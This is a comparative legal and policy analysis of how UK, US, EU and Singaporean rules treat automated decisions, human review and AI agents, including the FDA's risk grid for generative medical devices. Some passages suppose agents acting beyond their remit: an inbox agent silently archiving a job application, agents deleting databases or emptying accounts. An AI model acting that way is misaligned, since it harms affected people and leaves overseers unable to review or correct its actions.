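The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

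The Act made it easier to automate decisions. Companies may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they tell those people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Ministers can also specify in regulations when human involvement counts as meaningful.

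The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains the test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For every decision, the reviewer must understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it affects anyone. Spot checks aren't enough, because nobody looks at the cases in between. A person who helped to design the system doesn't count as a reviewer.

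The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If someone clicks an approval button without thinking, the decision would probably not count as entirely automated under that test, though it would under the test for ordinary companies.

#### Employers who thought they were only getting advice

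For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO looked at how companies apply the test in practice, gathering evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them believed that their recruitment software only supported decisions, according to the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, but the evidence indicated that they were using it to make decisions without meaningful human involvement.

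In one of the ICO's case studies, software marks job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every candidate, but she reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button each time. Some candidates for a job can therefore receive a solely automated decision while others do not, and careful human review is least likely for the candidates who most need it.

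Employers have a strong incentive to work this way. ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 places. Spending five minutes on each would take one person about 21 working weeks, and the company bought the software to avoid that work. Many employers thought the rules didn't apply to them, so they hadn't set up the required safeguards. Many did, however, have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection.

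The employers had volunteered, and the ICO stresses that this was not an audit, so the findings don't show how common the problem is across the economy. In a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% reported automating rejections entirely, which suggests that the problem isn't rare. By the end of March 2026, 16 companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations, according to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026).

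### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for racial and gender bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

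The city's rules narrow "substantially assist" to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. If a score counts for 30% of a hiring decision and an interview for 40%, the employer doesn't need an audit, even though the score might decide who gets the job.

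For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. The researchers didn't conclude that the rest were breaking the law. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit uses no such software, thinks its software falls below the threshold, or is ignoring the law.

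The city's enforcement agency received only two complaints in about two years, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. Candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists, and they were supposed to learn about it from the missing notice. The agency also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

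The studies support the criticism that it is hard to enforce a threshold based on how much weight an employer gives a score if the employer judges this privately and doesn't have to record the answer.

### California narrows its definition

California could draw on New York's experience when it wrote its own rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) would have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, including a score that a human reviewer used as a primary factor. Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, and the final rules were narrower, as Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports. They cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making.

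A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output "to make a decision without human involvement", according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information; and
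- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Critics told the California Privacy Protection Agency that companies would escape coverage by giving a person a superficial role, and some said that employers had already done this in New York. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its published replies to comments, the agency answered that a business can't "self-certify out of coverage". It said that analysing an output includes spending the time needed to do so, but it declined to explicitly require enough time and resources. Businesses complained that nobody could review all the relevant information, and the agency replied that they don't have to.

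On paper, California's rules still cover an employer whose manager barely glances at a score. In practice, as in New York, the employer is the first to judge whether she analysed it. California does require covered businesses to assess the risks, which may give the regulator more evidence to examine.

The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The duties on automated decisions start a year later, the National Law Review reports. Businesses will then have to give notice before using the technology, explain its use on request and let people opt out. In some cases, a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer.

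### Colorado covers advice that affects the result

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act, which regulated "high-risk" systems, with a narrower law focused on transparency. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

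Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when software is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The EU AI Act uses a similar phrase. The software's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law doesn't cover incidental or clerical uses, or software that only summarises information for a person, unless that software produces a score, recommendation or other inference that influences the result.

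Careful human review doesn't exempt a company from this law. The company must tell people that it uses the software and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can then ask for a human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output".

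The practical advantage of this order is that a company can't avoid the notice requirement by claiming that its staff think hard about every score. The drawback is that more companies have to send notices, including those whose staff review every case properly. The duties are fairly light, so this breadth is easier to defend than it would be if the rule banned the software or required a licence.

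Two recruiters might use the same scoring software differently. Anna glances at low scores and rejects those candidates. Ben reads every application in full and gives the score some weight, but less than the interview.

| Law | Operative words | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 after SCHUFA | "based solely on automated processing"; the user "draws strongly" on the score | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
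| UK | "no meaningful human involvement" | Covered | Not covered |
| New York City | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | Covered | Not covered |
| California | "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Colorado | "materially influence" | Covered | Covered if the score affects the result |

All five laws can apply to Anna's case, even though she makes the formal decision herself, but only Colorado's is likely to apply to Ben's. To tell the two cases apart, a regulator needs records of what each recruiter read and how often they disagreed with the software. Colorado's regulator can require both employers to give notice without first making that distinction.

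### Actions that aren't decisions about people

These laws protect people from decisions made about them, but much of what an AI agent does isn't a decision about a person. An agent that deletes a company's database, orders 4,000 of the wrong part or breaks a website may do serious damage without evaluating anybody. Colorado's definition includes an "action made about a consumer", but only in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. California's list is similar but shorter, according to PYMNTS. When a commenter worried that California's definition might cover agents that automate routine office work, the agency replied that the duties apply if a business uses the agent to make a significant decision about a consumer.

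The ICO says that software enforcing a fixed rule, such as rejecting applicants without the right to work in the UK, isn't making a decision, because a human made the decision when setting the rule. An agent told to "find me five good candidates" has no such rule and must work out what "good" means, so its choices are much more likely to count as decisions.

Article 22 could arguably apply to the company that runs the household's agent, though this case is less obvious. When the agent switches supplier, it signs a contract that has a legal effect for the householder, and it chooses that contract by analysing her bills. However, her instructions would probably bring the switch within the exceptions for contracts or consent. She might then have a right to contest the decision with the company, but this wouldn't release her from the electricity contract.

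Colorado excludes general chatbots that give consumers information or recommendations, if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. An employer who sets up such a chatbot to rank job applicants would probably lose the exclusion because the employer intends that use, though the chatbot's provider might not know about it.

An agent can also trigger these laws during an unrelated task. Suppose a manager tells it to tidy her inbox, and while filing invoices it also archives a job application that it rates as too weak for a reply. The rejection could be a significant decision about a person, but the manager may not know it happened, in which case she can't review it or tell the applicant.

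## EU AI Act: what the system is for decides, not who signs

Several laws on automated decisions treat Anna and Ben differently because she glances at the low scores while he reads every application. The EU AI Act puts their scoring software in the same class, because the class depends on what the company selling it says it is for. The company has to determine the class before either recruiter uses the software.

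The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, such as an employer or a public authority, also has duties.

### One definition for advice and decisions

The Act counts both recommendations and decisions as outputs of an AI system, but its definition also requires some autonomy. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), software that produces a recommendation by itself from a person's input is autonomous enough to qualify, because nobody specified the recommendation in advance. A company would therefore struggle to argue that its software has no autonomy because a person types in every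 case and makes every decision.

Software that only applies rules written by people, such as the ICO's example of a right-to-work check, probably falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system, even though it rejects applicants without anyone's approval. A program that suggests five applicants to interview, based on what it has learned from past hires, is an AI system even if the recruiter ignores its suggestions.

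Autonomy matters more at a later stage. The Commission expects providers to consider it when they design human oversight and other safeguards.

### Two routes to "high-risk"

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses.

The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product. It applies only if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Software that advises doctors on diagnosis usually needs one under EU device law, so it can be high-risk without treating patients.

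In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The term no longer covers AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or automation unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI system that decides which of four lifts should answer a call would normally fall outside the definition, while one that stops the doors closing on someone's arm would fall within it, even though both act without human approval.

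The other route to high-risk status is Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area are high-risk. In employment, they include analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

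Software can fall under that wording without hiring or rejecting anyone. A program that scores each applicant out of 100 evaluates candidates, even if a recruiter makes every choice. An applicant ranked 180th out of 200 may never have their application read properly, even if a person signs the rejection letter.

To identify a system's intended purpose, a regulator looks at the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, so nobody needs to show how customers use it. In the SCHUFA case, much depended on how strongly lenders relied on the credit score, but under the AI Act, a system intended to score people's credit is on the high-risk list even if no lender has used it yet.

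### Draft guidance and later deadlines

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which explain the two routes with examples. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to *AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Arendt. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It doesn't appear to have done so by early December. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

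The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also postponed the rules themselves. The European Commission confirms the new dates on its page about AI agents:

- The requirements for the uses in Annex III, originally due in August 2026, start on 2 December 2027.
- The requirements for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027, start on 2 August 2028.

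The delay is partly because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards companies need. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A company that sells an agent for ranking job applicants therefore has about another year before the high-risk requirements apply, although data protection law already applies.

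### Four ways off the list

Some software used in sensitive areas performs only minor tasks. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system from the Annex III route if it meets any one of four conditions, on the reasoning that such a system doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly and gives examples of what each covers.

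| Condition | Software that could be exempt | What would take it too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| Improving finished human work | Flags contradictions in an official's completed report | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting decision patterns | Compares completed benefit decisions with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
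| Preparatory task | Finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision | Recommending how to decide the case |

The Commission's clearest example of a procedural task is processing a visa file. Software may scan the documents, turn them into searchable text, put each one in a fixed folder such as "identity documents" or "travel itinerary", and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", hides any of them, suggests next steps or assesses the applicant's credibility.

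An official who sees the labels can still open every document, and she decides the case herself. But if she has 40 files to finish that day, she will probably start with the documents marked useful and may stop there. Folders can also mislead her, since a bank statement in the wrong one is easy to miss, but she can recognise that filing error without having to question a judgement about what matters.

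The condition on improving finished work requires that a person has already completed the task. The software may refine the result but not change anyone's rights or economic position. The Commission notes that lawmakers chose the word "improve" and not "review". A program that reviews an official's refusal and recommends approval would therefore fail this condition, even though a second opinion might catch a serious mistake.

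The condition on decision patterns leaves more room for second opinions. After an official has finished her assessment, software may explain how her assessment differs from earlier decisions in similar cases. She may then change her decision if she properly reviews the whole case. The software may not work out its own criteria from the earlier decisions and propose a new result.

Preparatory work comes before the assessment and includes searching, indexing and linking documents. It can also include giving an official general information, but not a specific recommendation on a case. The Commission considers that such a recommendation plays a decisive role, which is too strong as a general statement because some officials regularly reject the software's recommendations. A provider with good evidence of such rejections might argue in court that its software has no material influence.

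The Commission's reading is almost the reverse of the US medical exemption. The FDA can exempt software that ranks treatments if the software gives the doctor enough information to check the ranking. In the EU draft, ranking is a reason to refuse an exemption, however well the software explains it. The EU approach gives companies less reason to make their software easy to check, but it is safer for job and visa applicants when the person who could check the ranking has no time or reason to do so.

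#### No exemption for profiling

None of the exemptions apply to a system on the list if it profiles people. Predicting from a CV whether someone will be a reliable employee counts as profiling, but sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling.

This rules out most software that compares job applicants on merit, and it can also rule out software that evaluates someone other than the applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. That might qualify as detecting patterns, but the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, so it can't be exempt.

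#### The provider decides first

The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies for an exemption. Before selling the system, it must write down which condition applies and why the system doesn't profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. A regulator can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

Registration could prevent some of the kind of confusion seen in New York, where an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit considers itself exempt. An EU regulator can look up who has claimed an exemption. But a provider that believes its system was never on the list doesn't have to register it, so the database won't include every doubtful classification.

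### A reviewer doesn't change the purpose

The European Commission says that under the Annex III route, a system's intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant" of whether it falls within a listed use. Human involvement doesn't change that purpose, so it has no effect at this stage. A provider also can't obtain an exemption just by requiring someone to approve the output.

Human involvement can still help show what task the software performs. If an official writes and finalises a decision before the software corrects its grammar, that order is evidence that the software only improves finished human work. But if the software ranks applicants, a manager's approval doesn't make the ranking a preparatory task.

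The Act instead requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The provider has to design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. An approval button is therefore one way to help meet the Act's requirements, but adding one doesn't exempt a product from them.

There are good reasons to classify a system by its purpose. A provider can't know whether its next customer will work like Anna or like Ben, and the same customer may become less careful during a busy month. If human approval lowered a system's risk class, companies could also escape the rules by adding a token approval step, the same problem as with approved trading orders.

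The rule burdens providers whose customers review everything carefully, because their products need the same documentation and testing as everyone else's. That burden is easier to justify for hiring or asylum, where a mistake can change someone's life, than it would be for all office software. The list limits the burden by covering only some uses.

### Agents made of linked parts

An AI recruitment agent might have four components. The first extracts text from CVs, the second matches qualifications to the job description, the third writes a shortlist, and the fourth invites the shortlisted candidates to interviews. The provider could describe the text extraction as a narrow procedural task and the matching as a preparatory one, leaving only a small part of the product in the high-risk class.

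The European Commission wants to prevent the components of a combined AI system from being exempted individually. Several AI systems count as one if they work together and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The draft extends this principle to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

A component can stay outside if it is separable and doesn't feed into the assessment. For example, a tool that finds a free meeting room after the recruiter has chosen whom to interview doesn't influence her choice. The text extraction is different if the matching depends on it, because a missed qualification could keep an applicant off the shortlist.

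One passage of the draft denies the exemptions to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition that they serve a high-risk purpose together. If the final version keeps this passage and it is read literally, simple document-sorting software could lose its exemption because an agent uses it, even if the agent has no effect on anyone's case. The more careful wording elsewhere in the draft suggests that the Commission didn't mean this.

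The rule on linked parts works best when a provider has chosen the parts. An agent that finds its own tools might combine a document reader from one company with a scoring service from another in a way neither company planned. The draft refers to components "configured as intended to be used" for a listed purpose, which is hard to apply if the agent combined them during the task.

### Independent systems that aren't high-risk

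The list is based on uses, so a highly independent system can still fall outside it. Each system in the table is assumed to be offered only for the purpose shown. If a provider markets a general agent broadly without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's purpose.

| What the system does | Who makes the final choice | Listed as high-risk? |
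|---|---|---|
| Scores job applicants | A recruiter | Yes |
| Scores a person's creditworthiness | A loan officer | Yes |
| Grants loans to companies, using only business data | The system | No |
| Opens a border gate after matching a traveller's face to her passport | The system | No |
| Buys and sells shares for a saver | The system | No |
| Switches a household's electricity contract | The system | No |

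The company loans are outside the high-risk list because the listed use covers only the credit of natural persons, meaning human beings. An agent could refuse a manufacturer a €5 million loan without being high-risk, while a program that suggests a credit score for someone who wants to borrow €500 would be on the list. The manufacturer's employees might suffer more from a refusal than the individual borrower would, but the Act gives special protection to people whom a system evaluates directly.

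The border gate falls outside the high-risk category because it only confirms that a traveller is the person in her passport. If it also compared her face with a criminal database, it would be identifying her, and the Commission would classify it as high-risk even if it opened and closed in the same way.

A system outside the list must still follow other parts of the Act. The European Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people particularly relevant to agents. Since August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have also applied to agents that interact with people or generate content.

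The rules for general-purpose AI models, the models on which most agents run, do take autonomy into account. A model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether the Commission designates it as posing "systemic risk", which brings risk-management duties for the company that built it. A shopping agent that another company builds on that model does not become high-risk as a result.

### Covered, but perhaps badly

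*EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions. The Commission's view that agents are covered is the better reading. The definition's list of outputs omits "actions", which gives his concern some basis, but the list begins with "such as", so it isn't complete. An agent that submits a form has also produced a decision that influences a virtual environment, which fits the definition as written.

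Nannini and colleagues take the same starting point in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They treat agents as AI systems already subject to the Act and to data protection, cybersecurity and product liability law. Which duties apply depends on what an agent does and where it is deployed. They advise providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

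Gardhouse and colleagues argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that rules designed for conventional AI systems can suit agents poorly. They are concerned about how much the Act relies on industry to regulate itself, how it divides monitoring and enforcement, and what resources public authorities have. The exemptions illustrate the first concern, because the provider initially judges whether a system is exempt, and that system may behave differently once customers give it new tools.

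The two papers disagree less about coverage than their conclusions might suggest. Nannini and colleagues also think that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A law can cover a product and still require something its provider doesn't know how to do. For a recruitment agent, this is a compliance problem that better standards might solve. The problem with an agent that empties a saver's account or orders live fish for an office is that the high-risk requirements don't apply to it.

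The European Commission can add uses to the list without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed. In May 2026 it published its first annual review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*. Many member states saw no need for changes, partly because the high-risk rules hadn't started to apply. *The Commission reviewed its AI list* (Smith, 2026) reports that the review recommended no amendments yet and left self-help therapy chatbots off the list, but marked them for monitoring.

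The Commission doesn't have to review the eight areas themselves until August 2028. Its present powers don't allow it to add a category for agents that act with little supervision, whatever their purpose, so the European Parliament and the member states would have to change the Act.

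## Proposals to grade independence and consequence together

The EU AI Act's high-risk list doesn't depend on how independently a system acts, while laws that separate advice from action can leave out how much harm a mistake would do. Software that tells a man with chest pain to stay at home only gives advice, but he could die if he follows it. An agent that renames holiday photos takes thousands of actions, but hardly anyone would want a regulator to check them.

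Some regulators and researchers would therefore grade a system separately on how independently it acts and how serious its mistakes could be. The most detailed recent proposal is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026.

### Why two grades could work better than one line

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the FDA's idea with ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Under that standard, manufacturers consider both the probability and severity of each harm. As software becomes more independent, people have fewer chances to catch its mistakes, so each mistake is more likely to hurt someone.

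An example with invented numbers shows why both grades matter. Suppose two programs each make a mistake once in every 100 uses. The first advises people on chest pain, and they catch nine in ten of its mistakes, so one use in 1,000 ends in harm. If that harm is equivalent to losing $100,000, the expected loss is $100 per use. The second program orders printer paper without asking anyone. Nobody catches its mistakes, but each one costs only $50, so the expected loss is 50 cents per use. The expected loss from the advice program is 200 times as high, yet a law that regulated only actions would cover only the ordering program.

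This is the best argument for a grid, and it also explains why a regulator can't simply replace the line between advice and action with one based on consequence. If users of the chest pain program stopped checking its advice, its expected loss would rise from $100 to $1,000 per use, even though a wrong answer would be no more serious than before.

### The FDA's two axes

Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, from patterns in existing data. The FDA's paper concerns medical devices that use it, and has no bearing on software that isn't a device. Crowell & Moring list the four positions on the paper's first axis, which describes what the software does:

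- It gives *non-directive information*, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- It gives *action-directing information*, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- It *takes action under the supervision of a health professional*.
- It *takes action fully autonomously*.

The FDA's examples of taking action are prescribing a drug, starting a set of clinical orders and assigning a diagnosis. The 2014 international framework also ranks diagnosis at the same level as treatment.

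The second axis runs from limited to severe, according to what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes where several of the paper's examples fall.

| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust a long-acting insulin dose |
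| Acts autonomously | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

The chest pain advice ranks high, even though the patient makes every decision, because wrong advice to stay at home could delay hospital treatment that might have saved him. A bad suggestion about poison ivy would probably just prolong the itching.

Software that advises patients is already a device under US law, so the chest pain program is subject to regulation even without the grid. The grid would give the FDA a reason to ask for more evidence about chest pain than about rashes.

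The grid doesn't settle every comparison. Stroke treatment ranks above poison ivy because it is higher on both axes. But the chest pain program is higher than the strep program on consequences and lower on independence, so someone has to decide how much each axis counts. The international framework of 2014 settled such comparisons by giving every cell of its table a category from I to IV, but the FDA's paper assigns no such categories.

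#### Who is using the software

The same output can be more dangerous for one user than for another. The FDA is considering placing software for patients higher on the consequences axis, because patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer. It raises a similar question about general practitioners who use software in a specialist's field. It may also place software that measures something or processes a signal higher, even if the output doesn't direct anyone to act, because users often can't verify a measurement.

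These ideas resemble the current exemption's requirement that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA notes the similarity, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Under the exemption, whether a professional can review that basis helps determine whether software is a device at all, while under the proposals it would move a device up or down the grid.

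### Why "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the grade

The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum and looks at the substance of the output, so adding a disclaimer may not make a product less directive. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should".

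Suppose a woman describes her symptoms to an app at two in the morning. It replies that people with her symptoms usually have heartburn, that an antacid often helps, and that she should talk to her doctor. The surgery is closed, so she will probably take the antacid and go back to bed. Telling her to talk to her doctor gives her no new way to check the app's answer, and if the answer is wrong, she may be harmed before she can get an appointment.

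Accounts of the paper differ on how firmly the FDA holds this view. Innolitics states it as a rule, Hall Render reports only that such a disclaimer "may not" make an output less directive, and Crowell & Moring describe the agency as still considering the point. The cautious accounts fit a discussion paper better, but the reasoning is sound. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, calls the FDA's observation about disclaimers correct in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

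The Chamber objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that collects information for a patient to discuss at a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medication immediately. The distinction is useful because a doctor who will see the output before anyone acts on it can catch a mistake. Merely telling the patient to find a doctor doesn't provide that check.

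#### Conversations that change course

A chatbot can move from general information to instructions during a conversation without any single reply marking the change, so its first answer may not show what later ones will be like. For example, a user might ask what a blood pressure drug does, then mention that he feels dizzy, then give his latest reading and ask whether to take tonight's tablet. The chatbot might then tell him to skip it.

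The FDA is therefore looking at risk across the realistic paths a conversation can take. A developer would have to test long exchanges, including ones in which a frightened or stubborn user keeps pressing for a decision, because harmless answers to a set of single questions wouldn't be enough.

A developer could avoid most of this risk by making the chatbot send everyone to hospital, but the FDA also counts that as a failure. Unnecessary referrals cost money, cause anxiety and fill emergency departments, and people who receive too many may ignore a necessary one.

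### What evidence a higher grade would require

The FDA is considering an evaluation loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A chatbot can't be tested on every question, just as a medical student isn't tested on every patient she might meet, but both can take an exam and then work under observation.

The exam would be benchmarking, in which the developer runs the finished product through many test cases without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a developer would use those relevant to its product. They include recognising an emergency, adjusting a dose for weight or kidney function, giving consistent answers when a user rewords the question, and performing equally well for people with different accents. A product can also fail by refusing too many reasonable questions.

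One element applies only to agents and covers whether the agent plans within safe limits, detects when a tool returns an error, and stops for a person before doing something irreversible. The FDA would test the product as the company intends to deploy it, not just the underlying model. This suits agents well because the surrounding software determines what they can do.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check performance in real or realistic conditions. The FDA describes five approaches, from the least rigorous to the most:

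1. The developer runs the product on information from past patients.
2. The product runs alongside real care, but nobody treating the patients sees its output. This is called shadow deployment.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge how the product handled real cases.
5. Researchers conduct a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The median clinician would be an easier standard to meet than the careful and competent driver in Britain's draft principles for self-driving vehicles.

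A product's position on the grid would influence how much of this evidence it needs. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't specify how much scrutiny each region of the grid would get. The developer of a chest pain chatbot can infer that it would need more evidence than the developer of a poison ivy chatbot, but it can't tell whether shadow deployment would be enough.

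#### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. The company might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which sells services to device companies, strongly supports this approach. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a product that will soon change, and that paying for such a study can bankrupt a small company.

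Lenz doubts that the FDA will follow through. She writes that the agency has suggested a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomes the attention to monitoring, but that vendors don't always keep their products working well after sale.

The exchange makes more sense when the consequences are less serious. If a poison ivy chatbot gets worse, monthly reviews will probably catch the problem before it does much damage. In stroke treatment, the reviews would catch it only after the software had harmed patients.

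### What the comments say

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice varied widely. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight based on risk. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers mainly wanted developers, not doctors, to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them.

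The Chamber's comment of 19 October deals most directly with the grid. It supports the two axes and calls them "a meaningful conceptual advance", but says that companies and FDA reviewers lack a consistent basis for placing a product on them. The FDA has said that a disclaimer doesn't make advice non-directive, but it hasn't said what does. The Chamber wants objective criteria, with worked examples from different areas of medicine.

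It also raises the problem of cliffs, where a small difference in how someone describes a product leads to much heavier requirements. Companies would then design products to stay just inside a boundary and pay less attention to risk. This criticism is fair for a grid with only a few large cells, but it applies even more to a two-way split, where the whole difference in requirements falls at one boundary. Current FDA guidance already has such a cliff between predicting a heart attack within 24 hours and predicting one at some later time.

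The Chamber would let the grid influence how much evidence a company needs, but not which legal class its device belongs to. Existing law determines the class, and the Chamber doesn't want a second classification system alongside it. Covington also notes that the FDA hasn't explained how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. If the two systems stay separate, a product could fall in a moderate class but near the top of the grid, and the company would have to prepare for both.

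### Grading agents outside medicine

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, applies similar reasoning to agents in any field. It asks organisations to consider what affects the impact and likelihood of a failure. For example, an agent that can only read a database can do less damage than one that can also change it. Other factors include whether someone can reverse the agent's actions, how sensitive its data is and how much it decides for itself. The framework recommends requiring human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible step.

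Reversibility is a useful additional criterion for general agents. If the household's agent switches to the wrong electricity tariff, the householder can undo most of the damage when the contract allows two weeks to cancel, but she can't recover her only copy of a document if the agent deletes it. Both are single actions that the agent takes without asking. An organisation can usually tell beforehand whether a mistake could be undone, but predicting how much harm it would do is much harder.

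Other schemes grade independence alone. The five roles in the UK's Mills Review, from operator to observer, match a scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang published in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They treat autonomy as a developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. The scale makes it easy to describe what a person does at each level, but a regulator who used only this scale would have to treat an agent that sorts a person's photos the same as one that invests her pension if she were an observer of both.

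SAE International's levels for vehicles have the same limitation, but it matters less for cars. Any car on a motorway can kill someone, so the consequences vary much less than they do among the tasks people give a general agent.

Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose a traffic-light system for authorising what agents do, with a list of acts that people may not delegate to them. Such a list returns to a bright line for the most serious cases. If it included signing a will, for example, no agent could sign one, however reliable, and nobody would have to estimate the chance of a mistake. But a ban on delegating acts doesn't cover advice. An agent that drafted a will badly and told its user where to sign could do the same harm without breaking the ban.

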